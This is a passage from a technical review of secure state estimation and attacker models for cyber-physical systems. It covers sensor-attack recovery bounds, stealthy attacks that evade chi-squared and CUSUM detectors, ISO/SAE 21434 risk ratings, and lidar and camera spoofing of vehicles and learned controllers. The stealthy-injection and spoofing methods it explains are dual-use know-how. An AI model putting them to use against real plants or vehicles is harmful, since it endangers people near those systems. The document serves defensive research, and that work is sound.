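Conversely, suppose the plant stops being observable when a certain 2s sensors are removed. Then two different states produce the same readings on all the remaining sensors. If the plant is in one of these states, the attacker can take over half of the 2s sensors and send the readings that the other state would produce. The defender cannot tell which half is false.

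The balancing robot might instead have five tilt sensors, two of which the attacker controls. Removing any four leaves one, which is enough because tilt is this robot's only state variable. If the true tilt is 3 degrees, the readings might be 3, 3, 3, 8 and 8. A tilt of 8 degrees would require three false sensors, and there are at most two, so the tilt must be 3. The answer would be the same if the false readings were 8,000. With four sensors, the readings might be 3, 3, 8 and 8. Either tilt would then require two false sensors, so no algorithm can tell which is correct. Recovery is always impossible once the attacker controls half of the sensors.

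The tie still shows that something is wrong. Without noise, an attack can be detected if the plant stays observable after any s sensors are removed. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) relates this to error-correcting codes, which can detect about twice as many errors as they can correct.

The guarantee depends on what the sensors measure as well as how many there are. Suppose a car has three position sensors and two speedometers, and an attacker shifts two of the position readings forward by 40 metres. The speedometer readings are consistent with both the true position and the shifted one. A defender who looks for the explanation with the fewest false sensors will reject the one intact position sensor and place the car 40 metres ahead of its true position. The theorem gives no guarantee here, because removing four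 sensors can leave only a speedometer, which can't determine position by itself.

### A weaker condition and what it assumes

Liu (2025) argues in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* that the 2s condition is stricter than necessary, and that it is enough for the plant to stay observable after any s sensors are removed, even if the attacker controls more than half of all sensors. Liu's method computes the state once for each possible set of s false sensors, leaving that set out. One of these computations uses only intact sensors, so the true state is always among the results.

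The defender still has to pick out the correct value. To do this, Liu removes s + 1 sensors at a time, which requires slightly more redundancy, and looks for a value that appears repeatedly. With four tilt sensors, two of them false (s = 2), removing three leaves one, so the candidates are the four readings. If these are 3, 3, 8 and 11, the repeated value is 3. If they are 3, 3, 8 and 8, both values repeat and the defender again faces a tie.

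The method therefore relies on the attacker not coordinating the false values. In Liu's example, the attacker controls four of six sensors, and the true state is the only value that appears twice among the six candidates. The false values come from unrelated formulas, such as a nearly constant 2,000 on one sensor and a sine wave on another. Liu considers coordination very hard because the attacker would have to know the plant's matrices, solve for suitable false values and send them at the right times. But secure control normally assumes an attacker with that knowledge, and if the tilt sensors are identical, the attacker only has to send the same false number from two of them.

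Liu also gives a condition that guarantees recovery whatever the attacker does. As in the older theorem, a system with two false sensors can meet this condition if it has five sensors in total, but not if it has four. The weaker condition may help with independent faults, but it doesn't raise the number of false sensors a defender can tolerate when facing a capable attacker.

### What noise and the search cost

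With noise, even intact sensors disagree slightly, so the defender can't just look for matching values. Mishra and colleagues instead look for a set of sensors whose readings are consistent with a Kalman filter that uses only that set. In *Secure State Estimation* (2015), a shorter paper, they work this out for a plant with one state variable. They run a separate filter for every set that leaves out s sensors, and accept a set if each of its sensors passes this test over a long window of N steps:

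(1/N) Σ r(t)² ≤ c² P + σ² + ε

Here r is the sensor's residual, c is the factor that multiplies the state in the sensor's reading, P is the filter's normal squared error, σ² is the variance of the sensor noise, and ε is a small tolerance.

An accepted set may contain compromised sensors, but if the attacker controls fewer than half of all sensors, it also contains at least one intact sensor. That sensor's residual is c times the filter's error plus the sensor's own noise. Since the attacker can't predict the noise, they can't make the filter's error cancel it, and the residual looks normal only if the error is small. False readings that pass the test therefore do little harm on average.

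No method can do better in the worst case, because the attacker can always make s sensors useless, for instance by sending zeros. Even a defender who knew which sensors were false would then have to rely on the rest. With noise of 0.07 degrees, the typical error of the robot's predicted tilt rises only slightly, from 0.078 degrees with five intact sensors to 0.082 with three.

However, the guarantee covers the average error over a long window. An average error of 0.082 degrees over 250 steps would still allow a single error of 1.3 degrees, and the robot may fall before the window ends. A different guarantee applies if the noise has a fixed upper limit. As *Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication* recounts, the worst-case error is then proportional to that limit, with no averaging.

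The number of sets to check grows quickly, from 10 ways to choose two false sensors out of five to 15,504 ways to choose five out of 20 and about 10 billion ways to choose ten out of 50. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Shoukry and Tabuada avoid the full search by using gradient descent to adjust the state and the false amounts together, while allowing at most s false sensors. In their simulations, this took about a tenth of the time of earlier optimisation methods. Mishra and colleagues shorten the search with a logic solver. A robot with a few sensors can try every set, so the search time matters mainly for large networks such as power grids.

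### How far an attacker can go without an alarm

If the attacker controls every sensor, the sparse guarantee no longer applies, and any bound on the damage has to come from the anomaly detector. The reachable set contains every state the attacker can drive the plant to without raising an alarm. The residuals that a chi-squared detector permits form an ellipsoid, and this attacker can choose any of them. At each step, the plant's dynamics transform the ellipsoid of earlier estimation errors, and the new residual adds another ellipsoid. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* sums these ellipsoids and encloses the result in a larger one. If the plant is stable without control, old contributions shrink over time and the sum stays finite.

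For the stable variant of the robot, the estimate can be wrong by up to six times the largest permitted residual. With noise of 0.07 degrees, a three-sigma detector permits residuals of up to 0.33 degrees, so the error can reach about 2 degrees.

This bound covers only attackers who never trigger an alarm. The same paper considers a "hidden" attack, which triggers alarms exactly as often as noise normally does. If the false-alarm rate is 5%, the attacker can send any value in one step out of twenty, so the reachable set has no limit. But in simulations, the set grew noticeably only when the detector's statistic in those steps was at least ten times the threshold. Operators who investigate every alarm would catch such an attack, but those who have learned to dismiss isolated alarms might not.

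The reachable set matters most where it extends beyond the safe states. In *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets*, Escudero, Chong and colleagues (2023) compare the two sets to build a second alarm. They calculate which commands the controller could issue during a stealthy attack while the plant is still safe. A command outside that set indicates that the plant is heading for a dangerous state, even if all residuals look normal. The monitor needs only the command signal, so the attacker has fewer signals to tamper with.

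### Detectors with and without memory

A chi-squared detector usually judges each step separately. A cumulative sum detector, often called CUSUM, remembers earlier residuals:

S(t+1) = max(0, S(t) + |r(t)| − δ)

The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold, then resets S to zero. The designer sets δ slightly above the normal average of |r|, so that S keeps returning to zero in normal operation. An attacker can raise S to the threshold once without an alarm, but after that any residual above δ triggers one. For the stable robot, the average of |r| is 0.09 degrees, so δ might be 0.11 degrees. The largest error the attacker can sustain then falls from 2 degrees to 6 × 0.11, or about 0.7 degrees.

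Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), tested whether this advantage holds in practice. Their attacker knows the detector and its threshold, and always stays just below that threshold. Every detector would have a hit rate of zero against such an attacker, so they compared detectors by how far the attacker could move the plant in a given time and by the expected time between false alarms.

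Urbina and colleagues tested attacks on a tank in a room-sized water treatment plant. The controller closes the inlet when the reading reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres. To cause an overflow, the attacker makes the reported level rise more slowly than the real one until they differ by 0.3 metres. The team ran 20 undetected attacks, which lasted 40 minutes on average. A detector without memory prevented an overflow only if its threshold was low enough to cause many false alarms. The cumulative sum detector could prevent one with a false alarm about every 170 minutes.

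The cumulative sum also did better than the detector without memory on data from a large American water utility and in a simulated power grid. In the grid, the detector without memory was better only at settings that produced a false alarm every two or three seconds. Yet most of the earlier work that Urbina and colleagues surveyed used detectors without memory. Their results are measurements against an attacker who takes the largest undetected deviation available at each step. They don't prove a limit on the damage, because an attacker who planned ahead might do more.

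The controller can also limit the damage. When the attacker controlled an actuator in the simulated grid, a controller that also responds to accumulated past error (integral control) eventually brought the frequency back to 60 hertz. The brief deviation before that could still be harmful, because a sudden change of more than half a hertz can damage generators. Integral control made no difference to the long-term effect of false sensor readings.

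### Authenticating a reading now and then

None of these detectors can bound the error if the system is perfectly attackable, as the original balancing robot is. Cryptography can restore a bound. The sender computes a short tag, called a message authentication code, from the reading and a secret key, and the controller uses the tag to check whether anyone altered the reading in transit. Tagging every message takes computing time and bandwidth that small controllers may not have.

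*Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication* proves that, for some kinds of detector, authenticating readings from some sensors once in every interval of limited length keeps the estimation error bounded. This holds even if the attacker can alter all other readings and knows when the checks will happen.

The unstable robot shows why, if we ignore noise. Its three-sigma threshold is 0.36 degrees and its filter gain is 0.66, so the attacker can shift the estimate by at most 0.24 degrees per step without raising an alarm. An existing error grows by a fifth of its size per step. Once it passes 0.24 / 0.2 = 1.2 degrees, it grows faster than the attacker can reduce it, and the next authenticated reading will reveal it. The attacker must therefore keep the error below 1.2 degrees to stay hidden, however long the interval is.

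The interval between checks matters if the attacker only wants the robot to fall and doesn't mind an alarm afterwards. Such an attacker can topple the robot in about 15 steps by keeping the residual just below the threshold. With a check every ten steps, the robot would be leaning by at most 7 degrees when the check came, but a check every 20 steps could come too late. Neither authentication nor encryption protects against sensor spoofing.

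According to the same work, a stealthy attacker may be able to cause unlimited errors when the estimator calculates the state afresh from each batch of readings, even if the plant is not unstable. One remedy it studies is a detector that also compares each new estimate with the one predicted from the previous estimate.

### Comparing the guarantees

The robot makes it possible to set these results beside the norm certificate for bounded errors:

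| Guarantee | Sensors the attacker may change | Allowed false amounts | Result for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm certificate | all | up to 0.1° per reading | lean of at most 0.14°, without noise |
| Sparse recovery | two of five | any | exact tilt, without noise |
| Stealth bound, stable variant | all | any that raise no alarm | estimate wrong by at most 2°, or about 0.7° in the long run with a cumulative sum |
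| Stealth bound, original robot | all | any that raise no alarm | no limit without authentication |

None of these guarantees implies another. If one of five sensors reports a tilt of 1,000 degrees, only sparse recovery covers the attack. If the attacker adds 0.09 degrees to all five readings, the norm certificate covers it but sparse recovery does not. A slowly growing error on all five sensors soon exceeds the norm budget, and then only a stealth bound, if one exists, can cover it.

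Sparse recovery with bounded noise comes closest to covering both small false amounts added to every sensor's readings and arbitrary readings from a few sensors. It makes no assumption about where the noise comes from, so the small false amounts can count as noise. The designer has to set the noise limit high enough to include them along with the ordinary noise, and the guaranteed accuracy gets worse in proportion.

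### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations need a model of the plant, and most of the theorems need a linear one. In another stage of Urbina and colleagues' water plant, a pump adds acid to control the water's pH, and the effect is delayed and nonlinear. Below pH 5, the acid damages the filter membranes. A simple linear model detected every ordinary attack the researchers tried. But an attacker who adapted to the detector could push the pH below 5 in less than three minutes when the detector used a more detailed linear model. With the best nonlinear model it took more than five minutes, and no model prevented it indefinitely.

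The usual alarm thresholds also assume Gaussian noise. *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Feng, Lan and Shang, 2025) simulates three connected water tanks with noise that takes extreme values more often than Gaussian noise does. A standard detector designed for a 5% false alarm rate had a rate of 13.32%. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms would also mean that larger attacks could go undetected.

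Feng and colleagues take 200 samples of the noise and consider every distribution within a small Wasserstein distance of them, rather than assuming one particular distribution. Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Their detector must keep the false-alarm rate below the target for all these distributions. Within that constraint, the design method tries to make the set of states a stealthy attacker can reach as small as possible. In the same simulation, the false-alarm rate was 4.85%.

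At the setting used for that result, this bound covers only noise within a region that the noise may leave up to a fifth of the time. It also excludes strictly stealthy attacks, which Feng and colleagues leave to future work, even though the simulated attacker has everything a covert attack requires by controlling all three sensors and both pumps.

The limit on the number of false sensors is the hardest assumption to justify, because it depends on the attacker rather than the plant. Five gyroscopes of the same model have nearly the same resonant frequency, so one loudspeaker might disturb them all. An attacker on the network that carries the readings may also be able to alter every reading at once. Separate wiring and different types of sensor make a low limit more plausible. Assuming a higher limit is safer but requires more sensors, at least 2s + 1 to tolerate s false ones. If the limit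 is too low, the method can fail without warning. For example, suppose two intact sensors read 3 degrees and three false ones read 8. With an assumed limit of two false sensors, the method reports a tilt of 8 degrees and identifies the two intact sensors as false.

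## The view that the attacker should come from a risk assessment

Risk analysts begin with the attacker rather than with the input, the sensor or the plant. They work out who would want to harm a system, what means those people have and which method would require the fewest resources, then test against the attacks that remain plausible.

### An attacker who would keep to the rules

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made this case against the research on small changes to images. Most papers on defending classifiers against such changes gave security as their reason, but few discussed a real attacker in detail. Gilmer and colleagues treat a threat model as the rules of a game, and argue that researchers who study a set of rules for the sake of security should give at least one convincing example of an attacker who would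 have to follow them.

Their taxonomy covers the attacker's goal (any error, or a particular one), the attacker's knowledge, the order of play, and the inputs that the attacker may supply. The order of play matters because a defender who moves second can collect examples of the attack and train on them. A car maker usually moves first, since attackers can study a car for years after it goes on sale. For the inputs, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real case of each kind:

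| What the attacker may supply | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, changed so little that nobody can tell | none found |
| A given input, changed visibly but with its content intact | a pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that doesn't look suspicious to people | a disguise that has to fool a face-recognition camera while guards are watching |
| Anything that carries a certain content | spam email |
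| Anything at all | a fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Gilmer and colleagues argue that a person who wants to cause a crash at a junction can put a bag over the stop sign or knock it down. They are responding to an example that researchers often use to justify studying small changes, in which someone alters the sign subtly so that self-driving cars miss it. Covering the sign or knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and defeats every classifier, because no sign is visible. Signs also blow over in the wind, and people wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them. Designers have to make the car safe when a sign is missing or out of place, and a classifier that resists subtle changes doesn't help with that.

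They also showed that protection under one set of rules can fail under another. The digit classifier by Mądry and colleagues got more than 89% of digits right when attacks stayed within its L∞ budget, but none when the attacker could repaint the background around each digit. Drawing a line on the image at a random angle also worked, taking a median of six attempts and no access to the network.

The stop sign argument is convincing for a single crash, but not for every case. A bag over the sign also hides it from human drivers, so somebody will probably report it within hours, while a pattern that affects only machines might stay up for weeks. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety can prolong an attack or make it easier to deny. But an attacker with these aims merely prefers small changes, and will make a larger one if a small one fails.

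### How engineers find their attackers

In *Modeling Security in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Burmester, Magkos and Chrissikopoulos build a formal threat model from the system's security policies, an assessment of its vulnerabilities, and penetration tests by people who know part of the design. Their attacker may exploit only the weaknesses found in this way. In their example of a pipeline network that carries Russian gas through Ukraine to the EU, the weaknesses are the gas flows and the messages between the flow controllers.

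*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) lists five kinds of attacker on car electronics: the owner, a workshop, a stranger who has minutes or hours with the car, an analyst who buys the same part second-hand, and someone who has taken over the car's software remotely. Owners are easy to overlook, but some want to defeat a speed limiter or turn back the odometer. Someone who shines a laser from the roadside fits none of the five, because they never touch the vehicle.

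*Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024) surveys 56 papers on physical attacks against vehicle perception and ranks eight kinds of attack by how likely attackers are to use them. Printed pictures of cars or people, printed patches, and camouflage stickers that cover a whole object rank highest. Laser attacks often succeed, but the paper says one set-up costs around $10,000, is hard to carry, and is visible to everyone in the street.

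### A worked analysis of false lidar objects

Car makers commonly do this work as a threat analysis and risk assessment, or TARA, under ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for vehicle cybersecurity. They identify what needs protection (the asset) and the harm an attack could cause (the damage scenario). They list the attack paths, rate impact and feasibility, and combine these into a risk value from 1 to 5. The example below uses the standard's sample scales. Its ratings are illustrative, and another team could defend different ones.

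**Asset.** The integrity of the lidar's point cloud.

In the damage scenario, a car on a fast road brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there, and the vehicle behind runs into it. Someone could die, so the impact is rated severe, the highest of four levels.

An attacker can make a lidar detect a false obstacle by using a laser or mirrors. Cao and colleagues consider a laser device at the roadside and one in another car, in the same lane or the next. They placed the false obstacle about 5 metres ahead, where it is most likely to provoke an immediate reaction. The second method needs only mirrors, which deflect the lidar's own pulses so that the echoes seem to come from an empty spot. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), four mirrors produced a cluster of points dense enough for the detector to report a car, and a simulated vehicle reacted unsafely on its way to a junction.

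Assessors rate the feasibility of each attack path by adding up points for the effort it takes, so a low total means an easy attack. A day of preparation scores 0, a week 1, a month 4 and six months 17. Public knowledge scores 0 and confidential design data 7. Standard equipment scores 0, specialised equipment 4 and custom-built equipment 7. Expertise and opportunity have similar scales. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and anything above that very low.

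| Attack path | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser, first team to develop it | 17 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 41 | very low |
| Laser, someone copying a published method | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 18 | medium |
| Mirrors | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 | high |

The first team needs to know the detector's inner workings, as Cao and colleagues' attacker did. The copier spoofs a recognisable car on an older lidar and does not need that knowledge.

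**Risk.** One of the standard's sample formulas is

R = 1 + I × F

where I is 2 for a severe impact, and F is 0, 1, 1.5 or 2 for very low, low, medium or high feasibility. The three paths score 1, 4 and 5. The standard suggests rating a threat by its most feasible path, so this one gets a 5.

The manufacturer can then avoid the risk, reduce it, share it or accept it. A lidar with random pulse timing would stop the laser from drawing a chosen shape, but the risk value would stay at 5 because the mirrors return the lidar's own pulses and would still work.

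Dropping a cardboard box from a bridge may be even easier than using the mirrors, since it takes no skill or equipment. In Breier and Hou's terms, one path dominates another if it can cause at least the same damage and is no harder on any of the five factors. The dominated path can't raise the risk while the other remains open. If the car brakes just as hard for the box, dropping it dominates both lidar attacks, much as knocking over the stop sign dominates altering it subtly. No defence can close this path, because a car has to brake for real obstacles. The lidar attacks then matter only if the attacker wants something the box can't achieve, such as stopping every car that passes or leaving nothing on the road.

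A threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) describes the attacker, which is only part of a threat model. For the mirror attack, it gives the attacker's goal (hard braking on an empty road), access (light that reaches the lidar from outside) and knowledge (whatever is public). The tester still has to work out from physics how many mirrors, and of what size, would work at a given distance, and decide how hard the car must brake for the attack to count as a success.

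### What laws and standards require

UN Regulation No. 155 makes risk assessment a condition for approving new types of vehicle in the countries that apply it. The manufacturer must have a cybersecurity management system and assess the risks to the vehicle type, taking into account a list of threats in an annex. Breier and Hou cite two examples from the list, stolen cryptographic keys and debug ports left over from development. Another entry covers tampering with what a sensor measures, for instance by holding a magnet to a gearbox sensor.

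The regulation is in force, and the EU's current version, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), includes amendments up to January 2025. One amendment improved the explanations and examples of spoofing, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155* dates it to January 2024. GlobalAutoRegs also lists proposals from May 2026 on converted vehicles and on ordinary equipment that draws only power from the vehicle. According to the British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the requirements closely match ISO/SAE 21434. The requirements apply to cars, goods vehicles, trailers with electronic control units and some automated quads, but not to drones or factory robots.

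ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is voluntary guidance on the safety of AI in road vehicles. It recommends redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the data. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, consider it the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning in cars. The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is also voluntary, and gives manufacturers a common vocabulary for attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge.

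Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding and more specific. Providers of high-risk AI systems must make them accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to make a model err. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these requirements to AI in regulated products from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that by up to a year. Pavlitska and colleagues count automated driving among the high-risk uses, but the article affects type-approved vehicles only indirectly, through the Commission's duty to take its requirements into account when writing vehicle rules.

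The EU Machinery Regulation, which covers factory robots, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to build control systems that withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard, as far as the circumstances and risks require. An outside body must also assess some safety components that use machine learning.

None of these texts prescribes a threat model for learned perception. Article 15 comes closest by naming misleading inputs as a kind of attack, but it does not specify what the attacker knows, what they may change or what counts as failure. The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" in the Machinery Regulation leaves manufacturers to answer the same questions in their risk assessments. Two companies could therefore test similar camera-based perception models against different attackers and both comply.

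### How much judgement a rating contains

In the lidar example, the risk from the laser is 1 if the assessors assume that the attacker invents the attack and 4 if they assume that the attacker copies it. Breier and Hou found the same problem in attacks on control units. An electromagnetic pulse that makes a unit accept false firmware scores 27 points, or very low feasibility, for the first team to develop the attack. It scores 11 points, or high feasibility, for an owner who follows published instructions. Varying the attacker's starting knowledge and access to the car produced all four feasibility ratings for this one attack.

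The standard also includes two simpler methods, both of which rate any attack that needs physical access as very low. These methods are awkward to apply to a laser beam from across the road. The simplest one rates the attack very low if the team classes it as physical, but medium if the team classes it as coming from an adjacent position.

Risk assessments can also contain simple mistakes. In a dissertation on automated and remotely driven vehicles, Ghosh rates a remote attack that causes lens flare in a camera. The points add up to 34, which is very low on the scale, but the table lists the attack as medium. With the correct rating, the highest risk value for this attack falls from 4 to 1. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, doubt that the effort of attacking machine learning in vehicles can be expressed as a single figure. They measured it with four values and concluded that these have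 to be interpreted individually.

Defenders of the method can reply that every threat model involves judgement, and that a TARA at least records it so that a reviewer can challenge each number. A team that picks an L∞ budget of 0.1 also makes a judgement, but records less of its reasoning. Breier and Hou also propose rules to limit optimism. Under these rules, analysts should assume an attacker who copies a known method, and should give a component no credit for resisting attack until test results or a documented evaluation support it. The rules are sensible, but Breier and Hou have not yet measured whether they lead different teams to agree. They also say that sensor spoofing needs its own interpretation of feasibility, so there are no agreed reference values for the points in the lidar table.

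### What the risk value leaves out

A standard risk value doesn't account for whether anyone would notice the attack. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) demonstrates the consequences with a simulated car that keeps its lane at 20 km/h. The attacker intercepts data between the sensor that measures the car's position in the lane and the steering computer. The attacker records normal traffic on the car's internal network and fits a statistical model that predicts each position reading from earlier data, then sends the steering computer the prediction plus an offset that grows slowly to a fixed size.

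The controller steered the car 1.25 metres off its intended path, beyond the 0.9-metre limit, and the car stayed outside the limit for 9.2 of the 9.6 seconds under attack. None of seven monitors raised an alarm on more than 2.4% of the readings, compared with 1% in normal driving. A second attack, which sent random numbers, set off the best monitor on 99.9% of readings but got the same risk value as the first, 5.

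ud din and Ahmed propose to multiply impact and feasibility by the share of attacked readings that the best monitor misses:

R = 1 + I × F × E

This lowers the risk value of the random attack to 1.01 and leaves that of the stealthy attack at 4.91. But the car under random attack strayed by almost 25 metres in the simulation, so a value near 1 is justified only if a backup system takes over in time when the alarm sounds.

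The ratings also don't account for the size of the fleet. The impact rating is severe whether one car crashes or a hundred do, and the feasibility rating describes the effort a single attack takes. But cars of the same model run the same software. An attacker may spend six months on the first car and almost no time on the rest, so even if such attackers are rare, one of them can do great damage.

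Breier and Hou ask whether an attack on one unit also works on others. If it does, and the impact is major or severe, they require test evidence however difficult the attack seems. They also assume unlimited opportunity when all units share the same secret, because the attacker can buy one and study it at home. This approach suits stolen keys, which work anywhere. Attacks on perception can be harder to spread. A sticker design may work on the whole fleet, but somebody still has to put up a sticker at every junction, and a laser reaches only the cars that pass it. Poisoned training data does affect the whole fleet, because every car receives the damaged network.

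Rare attackers also raise the question of how much ordinary performance a defence may cost. Gilmer and colleagues hold that a defence which causes more errors on ordinary images makes a system less secure, because an attacker can simply wait for one of those errors. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees in a separate passage of the same paper. What matters in Goodfellow's view is whether attackers can find an error easily and repeat it, and designers should weigh the two kinds of error by how often they expect an attack. If a defence costs c points of ordinary accuracy and gains g points under attack, it pays off when attacks make up more than

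c / (c + g)

of all inputs. For one defended network in the paper, the threshold was 7.1%, which corresponds, for example, to losing 3 points and gaining 39. Attacks on cars are surely much rarer than that. But the formula counts all errors as equal, and an attacker can choose the moment when an error does most harm. If an error under attack is a hundred times as costly as an ordinary one, the threshold in the example drops to less than 0.1%.

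### Attacks that nobody has carried out yet

Gilmer and colleagues want researchers to favour threats that already exist, while still considering hypothetical ones. This works well for spam, where defenders see thousands of attacks a day. Attacks on learned perception have mostly come from researchers, so an analyst who counts incidents will find very few and may conclude that the risk is low. In 2014, a year before the first lidar spoofing attack, a TARA based on past incidents would not have included false lidar objects.

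Ratings can also change while the car stays the same. For comparison, ud din and Ahmed also ran an older, model-based stealthy attack, which needs the car's equations, its Kalman filter settings and the noise statistics, all of which are confidential. It scored 21 points, which means low feasibility and a risk value of 3. Their own attack needs only recorded traffic and scores 8, which means a risk value of 5. In the simulation, it did as much damage as the model-based attack did with full knowledge.

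The usual reply is to reassess the risks regularly. UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to keep managing risks after production, and Breier and Hou would reopen a decision whenever somebody publishes an attack on a component in the same family. Reassessment helps less when the remedy is a different lidar than when it is a software update, since cars can stay on the road for well over a decade. Breier and Hou also recommend rating every attack from the start as if an imitator were carrying it out, which allows for known methods becoming easier but not for methods that nobody has thought of. A test against bounded sensor errors needs no list of methods, which is a reason to run one alongside the risk assessment even if no real attacker would keep to the bound.

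## Whether attacks should be limited by size or by detectability: evidence from learned controllers

Researchers often limit the size of an attack as a proxy for how noticeable it is. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVA*, let the attacker change each pixel by up to 24/255. They chose this limit because a larger change would be obvious to the eye and a much smaller one would hardly harm the controller. Tests of robot controllers use similar limits. For example, *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) lets the attacker change every coordinate of the observation by up to a fixed amount.

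Secure control theorists treat an attack's size and its detectability as separate properties. The attack on the balancing robot grew from a hundredth of a degree to more than 20 degrees without becoming easier to detect. Khazraei and colleagues argue that an attacker who controls the sensors would therefore not keep the attack within a small size limit. *On the Stealth of Unbounded Attacks Under Non-Negative-Kernel Feedback* (2025) measures an attack's success by the harm it does while undetected.

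Choosing between a limit on size and a limit on detectability requires knowing whether large changes can stay hidden in practice and whether small ones do. Learned controllers, which use neural networks to turn images or other readings into commands, provide useful evidence because researchers who favor each kind of limit have attacked them.

### A correct picture of the wrong state

An attacker can subtract 5 degrees from a tilt reading but not from a photograph. Khazraei and colleagues get round this by changing the scene. Let G(x) be the image that the camera records when the plant is in state x. The attacker picks a shift s(t) and delivers

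G( x(t) − s(t) )

which is the image the camera would have recorded from the shifted state. If a car is half a metre to the left of the lane's centre and the shift is also half a metre, the controller receives a picture taken from the centre. The attacker subtracts the shift from any other sensor that would contradict the picture, such as a gyroscope. The readings then describe a fake state, x − s, which plays the same part as the fictitious balancing robot did: the controller keeps it near its target while the real plant moves away.

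Training a network to resist small perturbations doesn't help against this attack, because the network's output is correct for the image it receives, but the image shows the wrong state. The attacker doesn't need access to the network or knowledge of the noise, but does need to know how the plant moves, because the shift must change from step to step in a way that is consistent with the plant's physics.

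Khazraei and colleagues give two rules for computing it. An attacker who has an estimate x̂ of the true state uses

s(t+1) = f(x̂(t)) − f(x̂(t) − s(t))

where f gives the plant's next state when no command acts on it. The attacker works out where the real and the fake plant would each go next and takes the difference. An attacker without an estimate uses

s(t+1) = f(s(t))

and can compute the whole sequence in advance. For a linear plant the two rules are the same, and for the balancing robot both multiply the shift by 1.2 at each step.

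The rules differ for a real pendulum, because gravity's pull depends on the sine of the lean. If the fake pendulum leans by 5 degrees and the shift is also 5 degrees, the real pendulum leans by 10, and the shift adds sin 10° − sin 5° = 0.0865 to the pull. The precomputed rule uses sin 5° = 0.0872, which is almost the same. If the shift is 40 degrees, it adds sin 45° − sin 5° = 0.620, but the precomputed rule uses sin 40° = 0.643. This mismatch is more than thirty times as large, and it acts on the fake pendulum like an unexplained push. An attacker who relies on the precomputed rule must therefore accept a higher risk of detection to move a nonlinear plant further.

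### Why a good controller can help the attacker

The main theorem by Khazraei and colleagues gives conditions under which an attacker with a state estimate can push the plant past a chosen distance, while no detector beats random guessing by more than a certain amount. Without control, the plant must diverge even if small disturbances push against it. With the controller running, it must return to its target fast enough to outweigh the nonlinearities in the plant and the controller. The attacker's estimate must also be accurate enough. If it is exact, the attacker can start with as small a shift as they like, and the detector's advantage approaches zero as that shift gets smaller.

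The probability that the guarantee holds is the chance that the undisturbed system would have stayed close to its target for as long as the attack takes. The attack takes less time on a more unstable plant, which raises this probability. The theorem's conditions are easier to meet when the closed loop settles faster, as is also true for plants without cameras.

A design that does well under one threat model can do worse under the other. Against bounded errors, the balancing robot did much better with a gain that corrects a lean in a single step than with a sluggish one. A designer who tests against such errors will therefore prefer fast correction, but in a nonlinear system, fast correction also makes it easier to guarantee that an attack stays hidden. For a linear plant with a linear controller, the choice of controller makes no difference to the stealthy attack. Accurate perception involves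 a similar conflict. For one class of systems, Khazraei and colleagues' guarantee that an attack stays hidden gets weaker as the perception network's error grows, but large errors also make control worse when nobody is attacking.

The theorem gives only sufficient conditions for vulnerability, so a system that doesn't meet them may still be open to attack, as Khazraei and colleagues point out. The theorem therefore doesn't show that designers would make their controllers safer by slowing them down.

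Khazraei and Pajic also show that, for plants without cameras, the state estimate under attack converges to what it would have been without the attack, provided the closed loop, including its estimator, meets their condition of fast convergence. An operator watching a falling robot's estimated tilt would see a reading that matches an upright robot.

### The pendulum and the car

Khazraei and colleagues tried the shifted-scene attack on two simulated systems. One is an inverted pendulum watched by a camera. A network trained on 500 pictures estimates the pendulum's angle for the detector, and a second network, trained by reinforcement learning, uses the pixels and the measured angular velocity to set the torque 100 times a second. The attack started with a shift of only 0.001 in angle and in angular velocity, and it drove the pendulum into the unsafe region with both the precomputed rule and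 the rule that relies on an estimate. The residuals looked the same as without an attack when the attacker used the precomputed rule or an estimate that was wrong by at most 0.05, but they rose when the estimate was less accurate.

With the published constants, the theorem doesn't cover this pendulum. It requires a measure of nonlinearity to be smaller than a measure of how fast the loop settles, but the first is at least 0.33 × 0.2 = 0.066 and the second is 0.057. The attack still worked in simulation, which is possible because the condition isn't necessary for an attack to succeed. The simulation is evidence that such attacks can work, but it doesn't confirm the theorem.

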